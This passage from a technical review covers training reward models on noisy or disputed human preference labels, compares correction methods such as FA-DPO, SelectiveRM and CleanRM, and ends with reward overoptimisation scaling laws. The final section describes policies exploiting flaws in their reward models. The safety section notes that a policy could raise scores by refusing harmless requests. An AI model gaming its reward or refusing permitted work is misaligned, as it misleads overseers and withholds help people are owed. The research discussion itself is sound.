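| True reward difference | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Learned difference, no correction | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Learned difference, corrected for 20% | unlimited | 0.5 |

If every label flipped with probability 20%, at most 80% of a pair's recorded labels could favour one response. The easy pairs exceed that limit, so both forward correction and rDPO keep increasing the reward difference between their responses. On the hard pairs, the correction restores only about a quarter of the reward difference that the noise removed. The better response still gets the higher reward in both groups, but the reward model greatly exaggerates the differences in easy pairs relative to those in hard pairs. Correcting each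 pair for its own flip rate would recover the true differences in both groups.

### Noisy labels do not reveal each pair's error rate

Suppose that 70% of the labels on some kind of pair favour the first response. This could happen if all careful annotators prefer that response and 30% of labels are flipped, if 90% prefer it and 25% are flipped, or if 70% prefer it and none are flipped. We can't tell from the labels alone which explanation is true.

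The ambiguity disappears if the flip rate is the same for every pair and careful annotators would be unanimous on some pairs. Any disagreement on those pairs comes from flips, so the rate measured there applies to the whole dataset. Forward correction, which Giorgio Patrini and colleagues developed for image classifiers in 2017, estimates error rates in this way. It trains a first model on the noisy labels and takes the error rates from the examples on which that model is most confident. If annotators make most of their mistakes on hard pairs, this estimate is too low for the rest of the data. In the example above, the estimate from the easy pairs would be 9.5%, about half the true average.

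*Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) points out that when every example has its own error rate, estimating those rates requires a further constraint. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists assumptions that include the error rates being limited, the rates depending on the parts of an example, and outside information about the rates being available. HOC, the method in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), compares each example's label with those of its two nearest neighbours. If all three examples share a true label, their given labels act as three labels for one example.

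A theorem in *InstanT* (2023) states that three informative noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify an example's error rates. With two classes there are three unknowns: the chance that the true label is positive, and the error rate in each direction. With three labels, the probabilities of each possible number of positive labels give three independent equations, but with two labels they give only two. Three labels on one example are a single draw, which isn't enough to estimate those probabilities, so a developer would still have to pool many examples with similar error rates.

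Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out how well any method can do without such assumptions. They measure relative signal strength, which is how much of the clean signal remains in the noisy labels. For preference pairs with flip rate ε, it is 1 − 2ε, or zero if ε is one half or more. In the example, it is 0.9 for the easy pairs and 0.3 for the hard ones.

Let s be the share of examples whose signal strength is at or below some level κ. In the worst case, any method trained on n noisy labels has an error rate above the best achievable one by at least

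s/2 + a term proportional to 1/(κ√n)

Training that ignores the noise exceeds the best achievable error by at most s plus a similar second term, so it is nearly optimal in the worst case. Adding more examples with noisy labels shrinks the second term but not s. Zhu and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to features from a network trained without labels. This classifier achieved the best result on CIFAR-N, a version of CIFAR with human labelling errors, without any noise correction.

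Their theorem covers only which class is more likely, not by how much, so it does not rule out distorted reward differences. It also describes the worst case, and a method can do better if its extra assumptions are true. Even an inexact assumption may be useful. According to *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), methods that assume one set of error rates per class have worked in practice even where noise may vary between examples.

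### Errors that follow a pattern

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies forward correction with a separate flip rate for each preference pair. Its method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), predicts the rate by logistic regression from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and their implied rewards. If the predicted rate is above one half, training moves the policy towards the response the annotator rejected. FA-DPO first trains the rate predictor using what the policy learned early in training, then alternates between updating the predictor and updating the policy.

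Xu and colleagues created errors that depend on content by generating a random logistic rule and flipping every label whose score exceeded a threshold. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked correctly. HH_Golden is a set of dialogues whose two responses differ greatly in quality.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no flips | 20% | 40% | HH_Golden, no flips | 20% | 40% |
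|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 99.2 | 82.5 | 60.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 96.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

On HH_Golden, plain DPO's accuracy is close to the share of training labels that are correct. The policy seems to have learned the flipping rule as if it were part of the preference. Early learning gives little protection against such errors because the wrong labels follow their own pattern.

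FA-DPO does well in this test because its extra assumption, that flips follow a logistic rule, is true here. Xu and colleagues made the test somewhat harder by giving the predictor only the length features, but real annotators' mistakes may not follow any such rule. Without added flips, FA-DPO ranked UltraFeedback pairs more accurately than DPO, but its win rate was no better (66.9% versus 67.0%). With 40% of labels flipped, it raised the win rate of the larger Llama-3.1-8B from 56.1% to 68.5%.

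Errors that depend on content can do more or less damage than random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME, the small-loss method for robot control, with different kinds of error. With 40% of labels wrong, a simulated running robot scored 309 under uniform flips, 270 when the errors fell mostly on pairs of similar movements, and 2 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model scored closest together. On a walking task, errors on similar movements did less harm than uniform flips (360 compared with 120), although scores varied a lot between runs. Swapping the labels of two nearly identical movements does little damage because their true rewards are nearly equal.

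An AI judge in the same study made mistakes of this milder kind. In a pole-balancing task, it mislabelled 46% of comparisons, mostly those between similar images, yet the agent still learned the task. The agent failed completely when labels were flipped uniformly at random at the same rate. In language-model experiments, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that errors on close pairs did about as much damage as random ones.

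Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods with no defence against noise. RIME came first in 6% of settings on the running task, and in 37% and 44% on the other two. Each of the four methods would come first 25% of the time by chance, so RIME did clearly badly only on the running task.

### SelectiveRM: leaving inconsistent labels unmatched

Two papers compare classic noisy-label methods directly on reward modelling, and each also proposes a method of its own. In the earlier one, published at the ICML conference in 2026, Pan and colleagues introduce SelectiveRM. It uses optimal transport, a way to find the cheapest matching between two collections. Here the collections are the recorded labels and the reward model's predictions. Each training step works as follows:

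1. An existing reward model converts every prompt and response into a vector. These vectors stay fixed throughout training.
2. The new reward model predicts a score for each response in the batch.
3. The cost of matching the label of response i with the prediction for response j is the squared distance between their vectors plus the loss between that label and that prediction.
4. The algorithm finds the cheapest matching that covers only a share κ of the batch. The most expensive labels stay unmatched.
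5. The reward model trains on the matched labels and predictions.

For example, suppose one answer in a group of similar, helpful answers is labelled "bad". The nearby predictions are all high, so matching the label with any of them gives a large loss. Matching it with a low prediction elsewhere means a long distance. The optimal matching therefore usually leaves the label out. If each label could match only its own prediction, the method would reduce to the small-loss rule.

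Pan and colleagues tested the method on ratings of single responses, which they converted into "good" and "bad" labels before flipping some of them. A small network predicted the labels from the vectors. The table gives R², which measures the squared error of the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average label.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
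|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| HOC | 0.138 | 0.418 | 0.683 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| ILDE (best older method) | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Forward correction and co-teaching helped slightly on every dataset. ILDE, which softens each label individually, came close to SelectiveRM, especially on UltraFeedback. Most of SelectiveRM's gain came from leaving labels out. On HelpSteer, a version that left labels out but ignored the distance between responses reached 0.279, compared with 0.259 for a version that used the distance but had to match every label.

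Pan and colleagues designed SelectiveRM for instance-dependent noise, but they describe the label flips in this test only by a rate for each class, 20% in both directions. The table therefore may not show how the methods handle error rates that vary between examples.

The method also needs an estimate of how many labels to leave out. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates, and the best κ in their tests was close to one minus the true rate. On SHP, where Cleanlab's estimate is far too high, this rule would discard almost half the data. Like Cleanlab, the method misses systematic errors, because the wrong labels agree with their neighbours.

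Their theoretical guarantee bounds the error only on the examples that the method keeps. It also requires a bounded, symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, and the cross-entropy loss used in the experiments has none of these properties.

### CleanRM: estimating error rates from a few trusted labels

CleanRM, from October 2026, keeps all the noisy labels and adds a small set of trusted ones. In their experiments, Pan and colleagues created the trusted set by leaving 5% of the training labels unflipped. One baseline, the trusted-data correction by Hendrycks and colleagues, trains a model to predict the noisy labels, then averages its predictions over the trusted examples of each true class. These averages give one set of error rates per class, which the method uses for forward correction.

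CleanRM instead estimates two error rates for every response x: μ(x), the chance that a good response is labelled "bad", and ν(x), the chance that a bad response is labelled "good". It has two stages.

In the first stage, a small network predicts μ and ν for each response. CleanRM uses them to convert the recorded label r, which is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", into an estimate of the true label:

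estimated label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes 1.14 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.29. These values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but their average is correct. A truly good response is labelled 1 with probability 0.9, so its average estimated label is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1. CleanRM then matches the estimated labels with the trusted ones by optimal transport, using a cost function like SelectiveRM's but leaving nothing unmatched. It adjusts the network to reduce the total transport cost. For example, if the estimated labels in some region are lower than the trusted labels nearby, the estimated error rates there must change.

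In the second stage, the reward model trains on all the noisy labels with a corrected loss. For a response with the recorded label "good", the loss is

[(1 − ν) · loss for "good" − μ · loss for "bad"] / (1 − μ − ν)

and the formula for "bad" swaps the roles of μ and ν. This is rDPO's correction with two error rates per example instead of one for the whole dataset.

For this comparison, Pan and colleagues trained a model on the clean labels and made each label's chance of flipping depend on that model's prediction, so the error rate varied between examples. The table again gives R².

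| Method | Trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | no | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | no | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| Co-teaching | no | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | no | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Hendrycks's correction | yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| TrainRef (best older method) | yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
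| CleanRM | yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The ablation tests show that both parts of CleanRM matter, and that the individual error rates matter more than the correction method. Replacing the individual rates with one global rate cut R² from 0.343 to 0.100 on HelpSteer, from 0.483 to 0.423 on UltraFeedback and from 0.803 to 0.689 on PKU-SafeRLHF. These results are close to those for Hendrycks's correction, which also ignores differences between examples. Keeping the individual rates but using forward correction gave an R² of 0.232 on HelpSteer.

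The HelpSteer results look more dramatic than they are. The reported errors imply that only about a tenth of HelpSteer's test labels belong to the rarer class. If 20% of the labels in each class are flipped, the rarer class makes up 26% of the recorded labels. A model that reproduces this wrong average loses about 0.28 in R², even if it separates good responses from bad ones well. Reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, so a constant error in the reward would do no harm. Neither paper reports how often the reward models rank responses correctly, which would matter more than R².

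The theory behind CleanRM also needs strong assumptions. The method can recover both error rates at a given response only if the trusted set includes very similar responses, some truly good and some truly bad. A trusted set of 5% may have no close match for an unusual response. The test also made the error rates easier to estimate than they would be in practice, because a model's predictions determined them. Another network can learn such a pattern more easily than the habits of real annotators.

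### Safety after reinforcement learning

In both papers, Pan and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO, using reward models fitted to noisy PKU-SafeRLHF labels. They tested the policies on three sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of responses that an AI judge rated safe in the CleanRM experiments.

| Reward model | Qwen3-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN | Llama-3.1-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
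|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.5 | 28.7 | 59.5 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 46.3 |
| SelectiveRM | 72.7 | 43.2 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 54.4 | 53.1 |
| TrainRef | 74.9 | 44.3 | 67.8 | 66.7 | 55.9 | 54.0 |
| CleanRM | 79.4 | 51.5 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

The gains are large, and the policies rank in the same order as their reward models. SelectiveRM's gains over plain training were much smaller in its own paper. On HarmBench they were 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.2 for Llama-2-7B, which was already safe on 95% of prompts. The two papers used different policies, judges and ways of adding noise, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

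A refusal counts as safe in these tests, so a policy could raise its score by refusing more requests of every kind. Neither paper checks whether the policies still answered harmless questions. Training also lasted only 20 steps, which is too short to test for reward overoptimisation.

Both comparisons are also limited because they used artificial noise and ratings of single responses. Pan and colleagues leave extending CleanRM to preference pairs for future work. The main tests trained a small network on top of an existing reward model, which had already learned much about good responses. When Pan and colleagues used other language models as the base, CleanRM's lead over TrainRef on PKU-SafeRLHF shrank from 0.032 to between 0.010 and 0.017. The same team proposed both winning methods, and neither table shows how much results vary between runs.

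### A few trusted labels or many more noisy ones?

A trusted label is most valuable where ordinary labels are least reliable. If a pair's label is flipped with probability ε, one trusted label carries about as much information as 1/(1 − 2ε)² noisy ones, which is 1.2 at a 5% flip rate and 11 at 35%. Developers who can afford only a few trusted labels should therefore use them on hard examples. A random 5% of trusted labels adds little as ordinary training data. At a uniform flip rate of 20%, it is worth about as much as 15% more noisy labels.

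Trusted labels can also reveal consistent mistakes, which collecting more ordinary labels would not average out. These mistakes are the part of the error that remains in Zhu and colleagues' bound however large n becomes.

Most older methods in the CleanRM comparison made poor use of trusted labels. TrainRef beat SelectiveRM by only 0.002 to 0.012, although SelectiveRM used no trusted labels. Hendrycks's correction and two related methods did worse on HelpSteer than four of the six loss-correction methods without trusted labels. CleanRM did better and needed few trusted labels. At a 20% noise rate, its R² stayed above 0.47 on UltraFeedback and above 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF when it used only a fifth of the trusted set, or about 1% of the training data.

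The trusted labels in this test were the ones that had not been deliberately flipped, so real trusted labels would be less reliable. Pan and colleagues suggest getting them from expert checks or repeated annotation. But if five annotators each have an independent 35% chance of mislabelling a pair, their majority vote will still be wrong 24% of the time. Shared biases would make it wrong more often.

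Neither paper measures the effect of spending the same money on more ordinary labels. The CleanRM comparison also lacks a reward model trained on the trusted labels alone. For a dataset of HelpSteer's size, 5% is roughly 1,400 labels, which might be enough to train a small network on top of a good existing reward model. Without that baseline, the results show that CleanRM uses trusted labels better than older methods do, but not how much the noisy labels add.

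## Is disagreement between annotators the same as error?

CleanRM, like most noisy-label methods, assumes that every example has one true label, so any other label is a mistake. Pan and colleagues illustrate their method with two replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy and reassurance. They say both replies are appropriate and neither quality matters more to everyone. Yet they treat the practical reply as the true preference, so labels from annotators who prefer the empathetic one count as noise.

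The Bradley-Terry model is less strict because it lets careful annotators choose differently, but it still assumes that they all share one reward for each response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a population whose members have different rewards.

### What training learns from a 70–30 split

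Suppose that 70% of annotators always prefer practical help, 30% always prefer empathy, and nobody makes a slip. The dataset holds many such comparisons.

| Method | Learned chance of preferring practical help | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic training | 70% | 0.85 |
| Loss correction for 20% flips | 83% | 1.6 |
| Loss correction for 30% flips | 100% | unlimited |
| Dropping labels that the model disputes | 100% | unlimited |
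| Dropping pairs without a unanimous vote | nothing learned | nothing learned |

The 83% comes from (0.7 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2). A correction that assumes 30% of labels are flipped would treat every vote for empathy as an error.

Plain training keeps the 30% preference in the reward model, but the policy still may not reflect it. Under the RLHF objective, a reward difference of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the practical reply by exp(0.85/β). With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both replies equal probability, the trained policy favours the practical reply by about 4,800 to 1. The policy would match the 70–30 split only at β = 1.

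Votes also don't measure how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot trained on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This hurts low-income students much more than it helps the majority. In the 70–30 example, suppose each person's preferred reply is worth 1 point more than the other reply to people in the majority and 4 points more to people in the minority. The empathetic reply then has an average reward 0.5 points higher (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1), although 70% of votes go against it.

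Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover how responses rank by average reward from comparisons pooled across people with different preferences. Standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance of beating the alternatives. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. DPO ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average reward.

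### Slips, and the need for one answer

Some disagreement is noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a small retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of the cases where they had called it slightly better.

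However, removing inconsistent annotators can change the majority's judgement as well as the amount of noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. People who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to vary, which could explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings.

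A single preference is also more practical when a deployed model has no information about which kind of user it is serving, as is often the case. Shirali and colleagues add that a widely accepted standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) follow this approach in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. Their method uses several votes per pair, and alternates between estimating that preference and estimating each annotator's reliability. It then gives contested pairs less weight in DPO, though under their formula a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one. An annotator who often sides with a consistent minority would tend to get a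 low reliability score, so their votes would count for less in other comparisons too.

### Asking the same person twice

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous either/or votes can't separate slips from lasting disagreement, however many votes there are. Asking the same annotators again can separate the two. With a 70–30 split, two different annotators disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, whatever the cause. If the annotators form two fixed camps, they never contradict their own earlier answers. If each annotator instead has a 70% chance of choosing the majority answer each time, they also contradict themselves 42% of the time. Subtracting the rate at which annotators contradict themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other therefore measures the lasting disagreement.

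Letting annotators abstain also makes it possible to estimate the share of people who have no preference and would otherwise pick at random. The proof assumes that repeated answers are independent once the annotator's stable views are fixed, so people who remember their first answer would look too consistent. The method also needs many votes. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single votes per comparison and up to 64 repeated ones. Developers would have to pool similar comparisons to get that many.

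Repeated labelling can't reveal every cause of disagreement, because annotators can each be consistent while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. If that explains the preference for empathy, clearer instructions might remove the disagreement, and training a separate model for each group would preserve a misunderstanding.

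### What annotators disagree about

The most detailed study of the causes of disagreement is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It covers the datasets MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. After setting aside cases where every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then sorted samples of these pairs by likely cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

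| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement is not annotator error. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. They inferred causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and almost any two responses differ in length or format. None of their ten categories covers careless mistakes, so the study could not measure how common these are. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), which sorted unreliable labels using annotators' notes, does list mistakes among its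 six sources of unreliability, along with subjective requests and differing criteria.

In a Malaysian study, *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three people per prompt marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking one winner would discard an acceptable answer. But participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. The 79% figure is therefore weak evidence on whether Malaysians hold distinct, coherent views. One of the paper's examples is more persuasive. A person asked when Malaysia became independent might reasonably answer 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia formed.

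Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can recognise when annotators disagree. They measured how often a model predicted a smaller reward difference for a pair of responses that split annotators than for a pair they agreed on, where chance is 50%. All the standard reward models scored between 40% and 49%, including those trained on every individual vote instead of the majority label. Giving each response a single reward makes the task hard, because a small difference can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups strongly disagree.

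AI judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner about as often when annotators split (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Most tests of noisy-label corrections use AI judges, so we can't tell from their win rates whether a correction removed a minority's preference.

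### Recording vote shares

A soft label p̂ can record the share of annotators who prefer one response. Geometric-averaged DPO (GDPO), from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, builds this share into the policy's probabilities. It replaces the probability of the preferred response y₁ with π(y₁)^p̂ · π(y₂)^(1−p̂), and that of y₂ with the same expression with the exponents swapped. It does the same for the reference policy. In the DPO loss, the logarithms combine to

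loss = −log σ((2p̂ − 1) · h)

where h is the implied reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. For a 70–30 vote, 2p̂ − 1 is 0.4. At the start of training, when h is zero, the push towards practical help has a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a hard label. But the loss keeps falling as h grows, so GDPO never settles at 70–30. It treats disagreement as a reason to learn more slowly from a pair, and still moves towards the majority. Conservative DPO with the same soft label would stop at a reward difference of 0.85.

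On requests for help, GDPO's responses beat those of a reference model 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for plain DPO and 83.3% for conservative DPO. However, the soft labels were based on PaLM 2-L's confidence, which may differ from the share of people who would agree. The paper leaves the use of real human votes to future work.

Vote shares require several annotators per pair, and a handful gives only a rough estimate. If the true split is 70–30, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will favour the less popular option 16% of the time.

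Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, did use human votes. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses on gender-related topics, with about three raters per response, and trained models with DPO to be less toxic. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous responses by 0.039. These methods left different amounts of training data. Keeping every rating left the most, and the unanimity rule left very little because raters disagreed on 85% of responses. Averaging and majority vote are fairer to compare because both give one label per response, and the gap between them suggests that majority voting discarded useful information. Lower toxicity doesn't show that a model serves minorities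 better.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a range of rewards for each response. In one version, a model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 70–30 vote requires the fraction inside Φ to be 0.52. Means that differ by 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 fit this vote, and so do means that differ by 5.2 with a spread of 10. Comparisons with other responses have to narrow the options.

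The method works with ordinary preference pairs, even if nobody recorded who labelled them or why. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When the model was trained on only one of these parts, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in reward for one part and 77% for the other. The share fell to 53% when it was trained on the combined data, which correctly indicated that something unrecorded had affected the labels.

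The spread also makes it possible to score each response cautiously, using the low end of its range. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to bypass safety training. A version that predicts probabilities for a fixed set of rewards reduced this to 13.4% when scored cautiously, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without cautious scoring, that version preferred the harmful response for 32.1% of the prompts.

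A wide spread doesn't show what caused it, because the theory counts random misjudgement as one more unrecorded influence. More detailed labels do help to find pairs on which annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model on all annotators' votes, including ties and whether each preference was slight or strong. It predicted preferences as accurately as standard models. It also ranked split pairs above agreed ones 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, which is better than chance but not enough to identify individual disputed pairs reliably.

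*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a distribution, but accepts a narrower kind of disagreement, in which annotators rate the responses differently but still prefer the same one. For example, one annotator may rate two responses "good" and "normal" while another rates them "good" and "bad". This definition doesn't cover the people who prefer empathy in the 70–30 example.

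### Separate models for groups or individuals

If the two camps are real and lasting, training a separate reward model for each camp would let each model learn that camp's preference correctly. Developers would need to know which annotator gave each label, collect enough labels from each person or group, and find out which model suits a new user.

Demographic groups are a poor substitute for camps of like-minded annotators. Models that Ali and colleagues trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings showed slightly more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. But agreement within each group was low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a separate model for each group would still average over most of the disagreement.

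Other methods infer hidden groups of annotators from the labels and train a policy for each group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that pairwise choices alone may not contain enough information to infer these groups, which is a reason to collect richer feedback, such as three-way comparisons.

Knowing which annotator gave each label also helps a developer who wants one policy for everyone. Shirali and colleagues show that a second label from the same person can be used to approximately correct DPO, moving it towards the average reward. If every type of user labels every pair, an exact loss exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no exact loss that optimises the policy directly can use the disputed pairs. To use those pairs, the developer has to train separate reward models, which takes more training and storage, and can then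 average their scores.

One response can sometimes satisfy annotators who disagree. A reply can combine practical help with empathy, and an answer about Malaysia can explain both dates. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes models that present a range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a perspective, and models whose answers match the distribution of views in a population. It is harder to satisfy both sides when they disagree about whether to comply with a dangerous request, and the developer then has to decide whose judgement prevails.

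## Do ensembles and weight averaging stop a policy from exploiting its reward model?

Ensembles and weight averaging let a policy train longer before reward overoptimisation sets in, but they don't prevent it. The combined reward models usually learn from the same preference pairs, so they share some mistakes, and their scores alone can't reveal a mistake they all make.

### How true reward rises and then falls

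Measuring overoptimisation requires a true reward to compare with the reward model's score, and collecting enough human judgements for this is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-weight reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90% of these labels, optimised against those models and tracked the gold score.

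They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. The gold score followed one formula for each method:

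best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α is how much true reward the policy gains as it starts to move, and β is how quickly exploitation cancels that gain. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest true reward at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. At d = 5, the true reward has fallen back to its starting value. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the harmful term grows only with the logarithm of d, so the decline is more gradual. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

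Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, though this result may depend on the training settings.

DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

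Simple random error can't explain the decline. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. A response with score s then has an expected true reward of

s · V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true reward and E that of the error. If the two are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of true reward. Errors of this kind waste part of the optimisation but never make the true reward fall. The fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed must come from something else, such as rare but very large errors, or errors that grow as responses become less like the training data. Removing random label flips would therefore not be enough to prevent overoptimisation.

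### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to how a reward model behaves under optimisation. They trained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times on the same preference data. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of them made the two models' rankings diverge further.

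The preference data therefore doesn't determine how a reward model should score unusual responses, so those scores depend on random details of training. Held-out accuracy is still useful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are about equally robust, even if they differ in size and training data. But their results were mostly averages over several training runs, so they may not hold for a developer who trains only one reward model.

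### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different responses are unrelated draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. The best of 2M draws lies roughly s√(2 log 2M) above the average, so even perfect use of the data can't gain much more than that. A policy whose KL divergence from its starting point is at most K can't gain more than s√(2K). Together, the two limits give

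gain in true reward ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further can't help. Ten times as many comparisons raise this threshold by at most 2.3.

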